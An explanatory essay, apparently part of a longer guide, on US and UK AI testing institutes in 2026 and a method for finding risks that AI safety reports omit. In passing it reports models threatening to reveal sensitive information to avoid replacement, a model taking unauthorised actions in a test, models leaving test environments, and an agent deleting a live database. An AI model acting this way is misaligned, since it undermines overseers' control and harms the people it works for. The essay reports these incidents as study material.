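Britain has continued to study loss of control since the institute took its new name. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers models' ability to copy themselves. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests, and the letter that Burnham released in November concerned the limits of current safety methods. UK AISI also continues to publish results for named models, including a July 2026 comparison of two Chinese models' hacking abilities.

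The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He also said that CAISI would keep evaluating AI systems and make sure they met national security standards. Members of both parties had already backed legislation to change the institute's name, so the new name is weak evidence of a plan to stop studying AI's dangers. In autumn 2026, after Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

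### CAISI from April to November 2026

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. Commerce Department officials, however, told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Her sources said Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job and who made the decision.

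In May, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, the Miami Herald reported. The same month, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Trump's 2 June executive order. CAISI would keep testing and share its results within the government. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

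Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June published by Senator Budd's office (2026). He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the administration's efforts to protect infrastructure and wanted the National Security Agency and CAISI to work together. His case for publication was mostly about competition. He argued that open results help American researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

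CAISI did publish two more reports in July. The first, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release. The second, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint study with Britain's institute. It found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

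Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall resigned on or shortly before 20 July, leaving the centre without a permanent head. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the departures, the missing web page and the halt. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

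In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two requested anonymity to protect people still working there.

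| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New name | Lutnick's public statement |
| April 2026 | Burns replaced by Fall | Commerce Department confirmed Fall's selection; the role of hostility to Anthropic comes from press accounts |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements removed from website | Visible change, with no reason given |
| June 2026 | Instruction to stop publishing | Unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal |
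| July 2026 | Two reports on Chinese models | The reports themselves |
| July 2026 | Fall's resignation | Confirmed |
| October–November 2026 | Staff answer to the White House | Unnamed current and former officials, in two news reports |

Gizmodo, Budd and Khanna all rely on the Journal for the June instruction, so they count as one source, though the repetition makes the instruction look better supported. Details also change in the retelling. Khanna writes on his first page that Fall resigned, but in his questions to Lutnick he writes that, according to public reporting, the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Proving exactly what officials told CAISI to do would require a published instruction, because a senator's letter is evidence only of the senator's concern.

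### Security, rivalry and competition with China

The Journal linked the halt to a growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a plausible reason to keep some results secret, especially those on unreleased models. Publishing a test also makes it less useful, because developers can then train their models on it. The June order had created a classified testing process under the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

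Security concerns explain the July reports less well. Kimi K3's maker planned to release the model for free download by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI reported publicly that the model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network and that its safeguards would not hinder this. That information is more useful to a criminal than a score for an American model whose owner can monitor and block users. If CAISI's only concern had been to avoid helping attackers, it should have withheld this report first.

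The evidence that officials let CAISI publish bad news about Chinese products but not about American ones is weaker than it seems. Both reports Budd cited when he praised CAISI's public work were about DeepSeek. But CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May and had probably kept most of the results private before anyone told it to. Companies lend it unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if it published the results. Both July reports also included American models for comparison.

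Rivalry inside the administration is another explanation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a clash between Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the June order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Officials who want control over testing have a reason to stop another office from announcing results, whatever the results show. But according to Reuters' summary, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage CAISI, so the White House didn't simply take it over against Lutnick's will.

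Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's institute receives. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's report, which complicates the industry explanation. However, a company can want a capable government tester and still prefer that it keep its findings private.

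The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, raises a more practical objection to the new testing process. It says CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. If so, the administration sidelined a small office with strong technical staff in favour of an agency that may struggle to do the work. Outsiders will find this hard to judge because the administration has declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

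None of this removes a scenario from American policy, since official documents still discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some test results also reach the public through the documents that companies publish with new models. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic list weaknesses there that Britain's institute found, but none found by CAISI. American readers therefore depend partly on a British agency for independent findings about American models.

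The censorship results are closer to an omitted scenario. America's AI Action Plan mentions government misuse only in connection with China. Under the plan, CAISI was to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna, relying on press reports, says that CAISI's latest evaluations leave these results out. CAISI's (2026) key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship. Censorship results wouldn't help a hacker, so security is a poor reason to withhold them. Officials may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, or a small staff may have concentrated on hacking.

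The centre was still publishing methods, even if it had stopped publishing what it found with them, so the Associated Press's statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In October Scale AI released a benchmark for chemical risks developed in partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

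### Accounts from company staff

Companies can keep research private more freely than government agencies can, and their former employees disagree about when this becomes suppression. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for more powerful AI, said when he left in October 2024 that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him. He also thought some limits were reasonable in a company, and had helped write OpenAI's. His account is more credible than most because he spoke under his own name and conceded part of the company's case.

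Wired reported in December 2025 that four people familiar with the matter thought OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after writing to colleagues that his team was under growing pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

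Current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had tightened its review of papers and could delay strategically important ones by six months. One said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear that it would look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave affected companies time to fix the flaws before it published. Most of the delay seems to have been intended to keep ideas from competitors rather than to hide danger.

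The best-documented accusation against Meta concerns virtual reality, not general-purpose AI. In September 2025 current and former employees gave Congress internal documents and said that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta said the documents were selected to create a false impression, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in that part of the business since 2022. The case shows that employees can support a claim with internal documents, but not that Meta has withheld findings on any of the twelve scenarios.

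TIME described broader complaints in 2024. Three people had spoken with more than 200 officials, experts and company employees for a report on AI and national security, and some of these conversations suggested that many safety workers distrusted the incentives behind their executives' decisions. The complaints reached readers third-hand and were more about incentives than about any particular withheld study.

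These accounts also don't explain the gaps in the safety frameworks. They are about jobs, a competitor's product and children, whereas the frameworks' most obvious omissions are government misuse and power seizure. Nobody in these disputes says that a company studied either scenario and buried the results. The companies may never have studied them, which would be consistent with the design of their tests or with strategic ignorance.

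### Whistleblower laws and the weight of testimony

Some company whistleblowers now have legal protection. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so the law would not protect an economist who complained about a shelved paper on unemployment. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

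American government employees have been protected for longer. A 2012 federal law covers some disclosures about censorship of research, including censorship that creates a substantial danger to public safety. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press still worried about repercussions for their old colleagues, so legal protection evidently doesn't persuade everyone to speak openly.

Anonymity makes it hard to judge a source's motives. The people who told the Journal about the June instruction may have worked at CAISI and resented losing their public role, or worked for an official who was competing with Cairncross. Either could have reported the instruction accurately but given a slanted account of the reason for it. Accounts from former company employees are biased against the company, since those who left satisfied seldom contact reporters.

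Testimony is more reliable on what happened than on why. An employee knows that a report existed and wasn't published, but may only be guessing about a superior's motive, as the red-team participant openly invited readers to do. The unpublished NIST study's existence is well established, and the political explanation is probable. CAISI's June instruction is also probable, but the sources don't establish whether security, rivalry or embarrassment mattered most.

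Withheld results can lead later reports to omit risks, because Bengio and colleagues, and others who review the science, can cite only what they can read. If CAISI measures censorship in Chinese models and doesn't publish the results, the next international assessment will have less evidence on that part of government misuse, and its writers could leave the subject out in good faith.

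## How a reader can find what a report leaves out

A reader with no leaked drafts or inside sources can still check a report for omissions in an afternoon. The steps are:

1. Read the scope statement, the definitions and the footnotes.
2. Go through the twelve scenarios and mark each one as analysed or as one of the five forms of absence.
3. For each harm, write down who or what the authors blame.
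4. Compare the summary and any forewords with the chapters.
5. Compare the text with earlier versions.
6. Look for documents that the same body wrote under other duties, such as a legal duty to investors.
7. Find out who paid for the report, who reviewed it and who approved it.
8. For each gap, look for another body that covers it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a good text to practise on. It came out in November, its main part is only 34 pages, and it covers mostly the same topics as the assessments by Bengio's group and the UN panel.

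### Scope, definitions and footnotes

Before its first chapter, the report says that it will not examine military uses of frontier AI, though it calls them "an important part of AI safety governance". The only reason it gives for this declared exclusion is its "research focus", and it doesn't direct readers to anyone who does cover the subject.

The scope statement also helps a reader find omissions that the scope doesn't explain. The writers define frontier AI as the most capable models together with the agents and other systems built on them. That definition might exclude an ordinary facial recognition camera, but it covers the use of Claude to build Mali's phone-monitoring platform. Their definition of an "AI incident" includes "infringement of rights", so neither the scope nor the definitions rule out government misuse.

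Footnotes often contain names that the main text leaves out. The report describes an agent on "an online coding platform" that deleted a company's live database, and only the web address in the footnote reveals that the platform was Replit. The report also cites "research" that documented models leaving their test environments and affecting real systems. The footnote shows that the sources are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of their incidents.

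The dates in footnotes help show what the writers could have known. The World Internet Conference gives 21 October 2026 as the access date for nearly all its sources. By then Anthropic had published its account of surveillance in Mali, Iran and China, and the Moscow judgment was three years old. Another footnote cites version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, dated 14 September 2026. That version has replaced the 2025 one, so it is the right starting point for checking China's current position.

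### Who gets the blame in the risk chapter

It is quickest to do the second and third steps together, in one table.

| Scenario | Treatment | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government misuse | Silent absence | Nobody |
| Power seizure | Silent absence | Nobody; "power-seeking" refers to AI systems |
| Loss of control | Analysed | Highly autonomous AI |
| Military use | Declared exclusion | Nobody |
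| Misuse by a company's leadership | Silent absence | Nobody |
| Harm from internal deployment | Test incidents cited, but only as evidence on loss of control | Models that left their test environments |
| Biological or chemical attack | Analysed briefly | Nobody in particular |
| Cyberattack | Missing actor: states | "Attackers" and criminals |
| Mass manipulation | Analysed | Nobody in particular |
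| Concentration of economic power | Bare mention, as a cause of outages | A few suppliers whose services might fail |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Silent absence; the nearest passage is about individuals | People who depend on AI tools |
| Interactions among many agents | Analysed briefly | Errors that pass from one system to the next |

No government appears in the right-hand column, and officials appear in the chapter only as victims. The chapter cites an FBI warning that attackers have used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials, and describes a fake video that made it seem an Irish presidential candidate had withdrawn. It says the video "circulated on social media" but not who made it. Such omissions are easy to miss, so it helps to write "nobody" in the column whenever the chapter names no culprit for a harm. Sometimes the culprit really is unknown, but a column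 with many such entries still shows that the writers prefer to describe harms without culprits.

Ignorance probably doesn't explain why states are missing from the cyberattack row, because the World Internet Conference takes its account of automated cyberattacks from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which covers state-sponsored attackers.

The writers discuss loss of control much more fully. They describe tests set in fictional companies, in which models threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. They say that nobody has a rigorous scientific guarantee that a superintelligent AI would remain controllable, and that losing control of one could threaten human existence. They also consider systems that improve themselves faster than their developers expected.

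### Governments in the readiness indicators

The writers don't entirely ignore governments' own use of AI, though a reader who stopped at the risk chapter would think they did. A later chapter assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It covers six dimensions, such as "verification and compliance", divided into 22 indicators. Each indicator rests on several yes-or-no questions, 130 in all. For each indicator, a country receives a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The chapter gives no overall scores or rankings.

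One of the 22 indicators deals partly with "the government's own AI use", so the writers evidently accept that a government can use AI badly. The indicator covers whether mandatory rules apply to government bodies, whether the public can see a register of government AI systems, and whether auditors have published an inspection and officials have acted on it.

However, the criteria are easy to meet. A country reaches tier A, the second highest, if it has a permanent AI governance body, mandatory rules for its own agencies and one further item, such as a training programme for civil servants. No question covers whether the rules bind the police or the intelligence services. The US budget office's memorandum, which exempts national security systems, would presumably count as mandatory rules.

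The questions about regulation have a similar weakness. One is whether an authority has penalised or banned a particular AI product. The answer would be yes whether a regulator banned a chatbot for helping fraudsters or for criticising the president.

A separate table links the five broad types of risk to indicators that could help with them, but it links none of them to the indicator on government use. This is weak evidence of an omission, because the table leaves out the whole first dimension, on institutions, to which this indicator belongs, and is described as listing only selected indicators. A safer conclusion, drawn from the chapters as a whole, is that governments appear mainly as regulators and, in one indicator, as users of AI who need auditing, but never as wrongdoers.

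### The summary and the previous year's report

The executive summary mentions "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", says that the conditions that could trigger them are poorly understood, and recommends keeping the option to shut systems down, but it doesn't contain the words "loss of control". An official who read only the summary would not learn that the writers consider the loss of control over a superintelligent AI a possible threat to human existence. The summary also doesn't mention the military exclusion. The report has no foreword by a minister or other dignitary to compare with the chapters.

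The same programme, under the same two leaders, published the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) a year before the 2026 text. The 2025 paper proposed a system of AI governance centred on the UN, while the 2026 text starts a new annual series, so the first isn't strictly an earlier edition of the second. Comparing them is still useful because it shows what the programme knew and had been willing to publish.

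Three subjects shrank or disappeared between the two:

- Military AI. In 2025 the writers warned that losing control of autonomous weapons could cause miscalculation, rapid escalation and even nuclear danger.
- The power of large technology companies. The 2025 text warned of monopolies and of "regulatory capture", in which companies gain too much influence over the officials who regulate them. In 2026, what remains is mainly a passage on financial institutions that depend on the same few suppliers and could all be hit by one failure.
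- Criticism of other governments. In 2025 the writers complained that "some countries" were using export controls and technological blockades to gain an advantage. They named no country in that complaint, and they dropped it in 2026.

Government surveillance isn't on this list because the 2025 writers didn't discuss it either. They warned about user profiling and invasions of privacy, but they meant commercial abuses, such as discriminatory pricing.

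### Sponsors, reviewers and other bodies

The sixth step yields little for a conference organisation, which has no investors or voters to report to, but it is much more useful for companies and governments. The World Internet Conference names the type of source behind each question, which gives readers a good list of government documents to look for. For government use of AI, the sources include follow-up notices, budget documents, registers of AI systems and audit reports, where auditors have to report problems that a strategy can omit.

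The contributor pages don't identify who funded the report or who approved the final text. All the institutions in the writing group are Chinese except the World Internet Conference itself, which describes itself as an international organisation, established in July 2022 with headquarters in Beijing (World Internet Conference, 2026). Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, chaired its AI committee, according to China Daily (2025). Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening of the conference's November summit.

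People from outside China also worked on the project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led it with Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The contributors include people from the British Standards Institution, UNESCO's office for East Asia and the non-profit SaferAI, as well as Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud. After a drafting meeting in March, the World Internet Conference (2026) said that the team would sort participants' suggestions and incorporate them. It has published neither the suggestions nor the draft, so outsiders can't tell whether a contributor asked for a section on surveillance.

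For the last step, the 2025 text includes the referral that the 2026 text lacks. It refers readers to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and to a global commission on military AI, which recommended a legally binding rule that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. It also names the UN Human Rights Council as the body that protects privacy and digital rights. For government surveillance, a reader can go to the UN panel's preliminary report, which at least identifies governments as users of mass monitoring. The World Internet Conference cites that report but omits its findings on governments.

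### Checking the reading with a second reader

Marking scenarios takes judgement, and someone who expects omissions will tend to find them. To reduce this bias, a second person can mark the same text without seeing the first person's answers, and the two can then compare results.

Suppose two people read *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and mark each scenario as present or absent. They agree beforehand to count a scenario as present if the report analyses it, even if the analysis leaves out an actor. Both readers mark loss of control, biological or chemical attack, cyberattack, manipulation and interactions among agents as present. They mark government misuse, power seizure, military use, misuse by leadership and gradual loss of human influence as absent.

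The readers disagree on the other two scenarios. The first reader counts harm from internal deployment as present because the text cites the test incidents, but the second counts it as absent because the text uses those incidents only to illustrate loss of control. The second reader counts concentration of economic power as present because the text discusses dependence on a few suppliers, but the first objects that this passage is about outages, not power.

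They agree on 10 of 12 scenarios, or 0.83. That figure flatters them, because two people who tossed coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reader marked six of the twelve scenarios as present, a share of 0.5. If they had spread those marks at random, both would say "present" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both would say "absent" with the same probability. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

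κ = (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.67.

Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.50, and the readers achieved two thirds of the remaining possible agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.67. A kappa of 0 would mean that they did no better than chance, and 1 would mean that they agreed on everything. A kappa of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of their answers are correct, because two readers who miss the same things can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

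Whether 0.67 is good depends on the scale. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify shoulder fractures, uses a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though it describes the categories as arbitrary. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, gives a stricter scale on which 0.67 is only "moderate".

With only twelve scenarios, one more agreement would have raised kappa to 0.83, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.50. The actual kappa is high enough to show that the coding isn't arbitrary, but it isn't precise enough to rank one pair of readers above another.

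Kappa can also mislead when a document omits nearly everything, as the White House's June 2026 order does. Suppose the two readers agree that ten of the twelve scenarios are absent and again split on the other two, each marking a different one as present. They still agree on 0.83 of the list, but because each marks only one scenario as present, chance agreement rises to 0.85 and kappa falls to about −0.09, slightly worse than chance. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a similar result for eight people rating extracts from medical records. On one question they agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.027. It is sensible to report both agreement and kappa, along with the number of scenarios each reader marked as present.

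The disagreements are more useful than kappa because they show that the two readers never decided whether to count a passage written to make a different point. They should decide, write the rule down and apply it to every document they compare. They should not recalculate kappa after discussing the disagreements, because their answers will no longer be independent.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to search for only one wording. A search for "surveillance" in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* finds nothing, although the indicator on the government's own AI use is relevant. A search for "monitoring" finds dozens of passages, nearly all about officials monitoring AI rather than people. In the 2025 text, loss of control appears in a table as "AI runaway risks". It is best to list five or six phrases for each scenario before searching, and to read the section most likely to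 cover it in full, even if none of the phrases appears there.

Critics also sometimes mistake a declared exclusion for concealment. The World Internet Conference isn't hiding the dangers of military AI, because it announces that it leaves the subject out and calls it important. A critic can still fairly object that it gives a thin reason and doesn't say where else to look.

A reader who skips a report's companion documents may wrongly conclude that the organisation overlooked a risk. Someone who read only the 2026 text, for example, might think this programme had never considered autonomous weapons.

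The hardest mistake to avoid is inferring a motive from an omission. A conference with its headquarters in Beijing may have left out surveillance to protect the Chinese government. But writers who only wanted to protect their own government could have condemned surveillance by others, and these writers accuse no government of anything. That fits diplomatic caution better, and it also fits a general reluctance to name culprits, since the main text doesn't name Replit either. A draft from the March meeting, or an account from someone who was there, could help decide between these explanations.

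In the World Internet Conference's country assessments, a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence of a law or practice. They warn that the law or practice may still exist.

### What AI tools add

AI tools can help with the tedious parts of this procedure, such as suggesting other wordings to search for, translating a Chinese companion document, lining up two versions of a text, or listing every sentence in which someone does harm. They are less reliable when simply asked what a document leaves out.

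Fu and colleagues' *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested this in its simplest form. Models received an original text and an edited copy and had to identify what had changed. They found added material well, scoring between 86% and 99.5% depending on the type of text, but their scores fell by an average of 57% when they had to find deleted material. The task became harder when there were fewer deletions. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions partly because they work by attending to parts of a text, and a gap leaves nothing to attend to. Scores improved substantially when the researchers marked each deletion.

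Those models were from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) found a similar weakness in AI systems that check doctors' notes. In one example, the researchers removed an important examination finding from a note, but an AI judge that assessed the note as a whole still passed it. A second system, which checked the note against the consultation one fact at a time, identified the missing finding, and a doctor who didn't know which version was which agreed that it was missing.

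A reader of official reports has a harder task, because there is no complete original to compare them with. The scenario list can partly replace that original. A reader can ask an AI tool about each of the twelve scenarios separately, rather than asking what a report omits. Each time, the reader gives the scenario's definition and requests the exact passage, the page and the actor. The reader then has to look up every passage, because the tool may quote a real sentence that is about something else.

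Tools also make the opposite error and find coverage that isn't there, as the classifier of the MIT AI Risk Initiative tends to do. This error is likely in the appendix on country indicators, which is almost entirely governance language. A tool could easily count the question of whether civil servants receive AI training as coverage of government misuse. Asking the tool to name the victim in each passage it finds is a quick way to catch this.

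If no person is available, an AI tool can serve as the second reader, but only if the first reader worked without it. If the first reader used the tool to find passages, its agreement with that reader adds very little.
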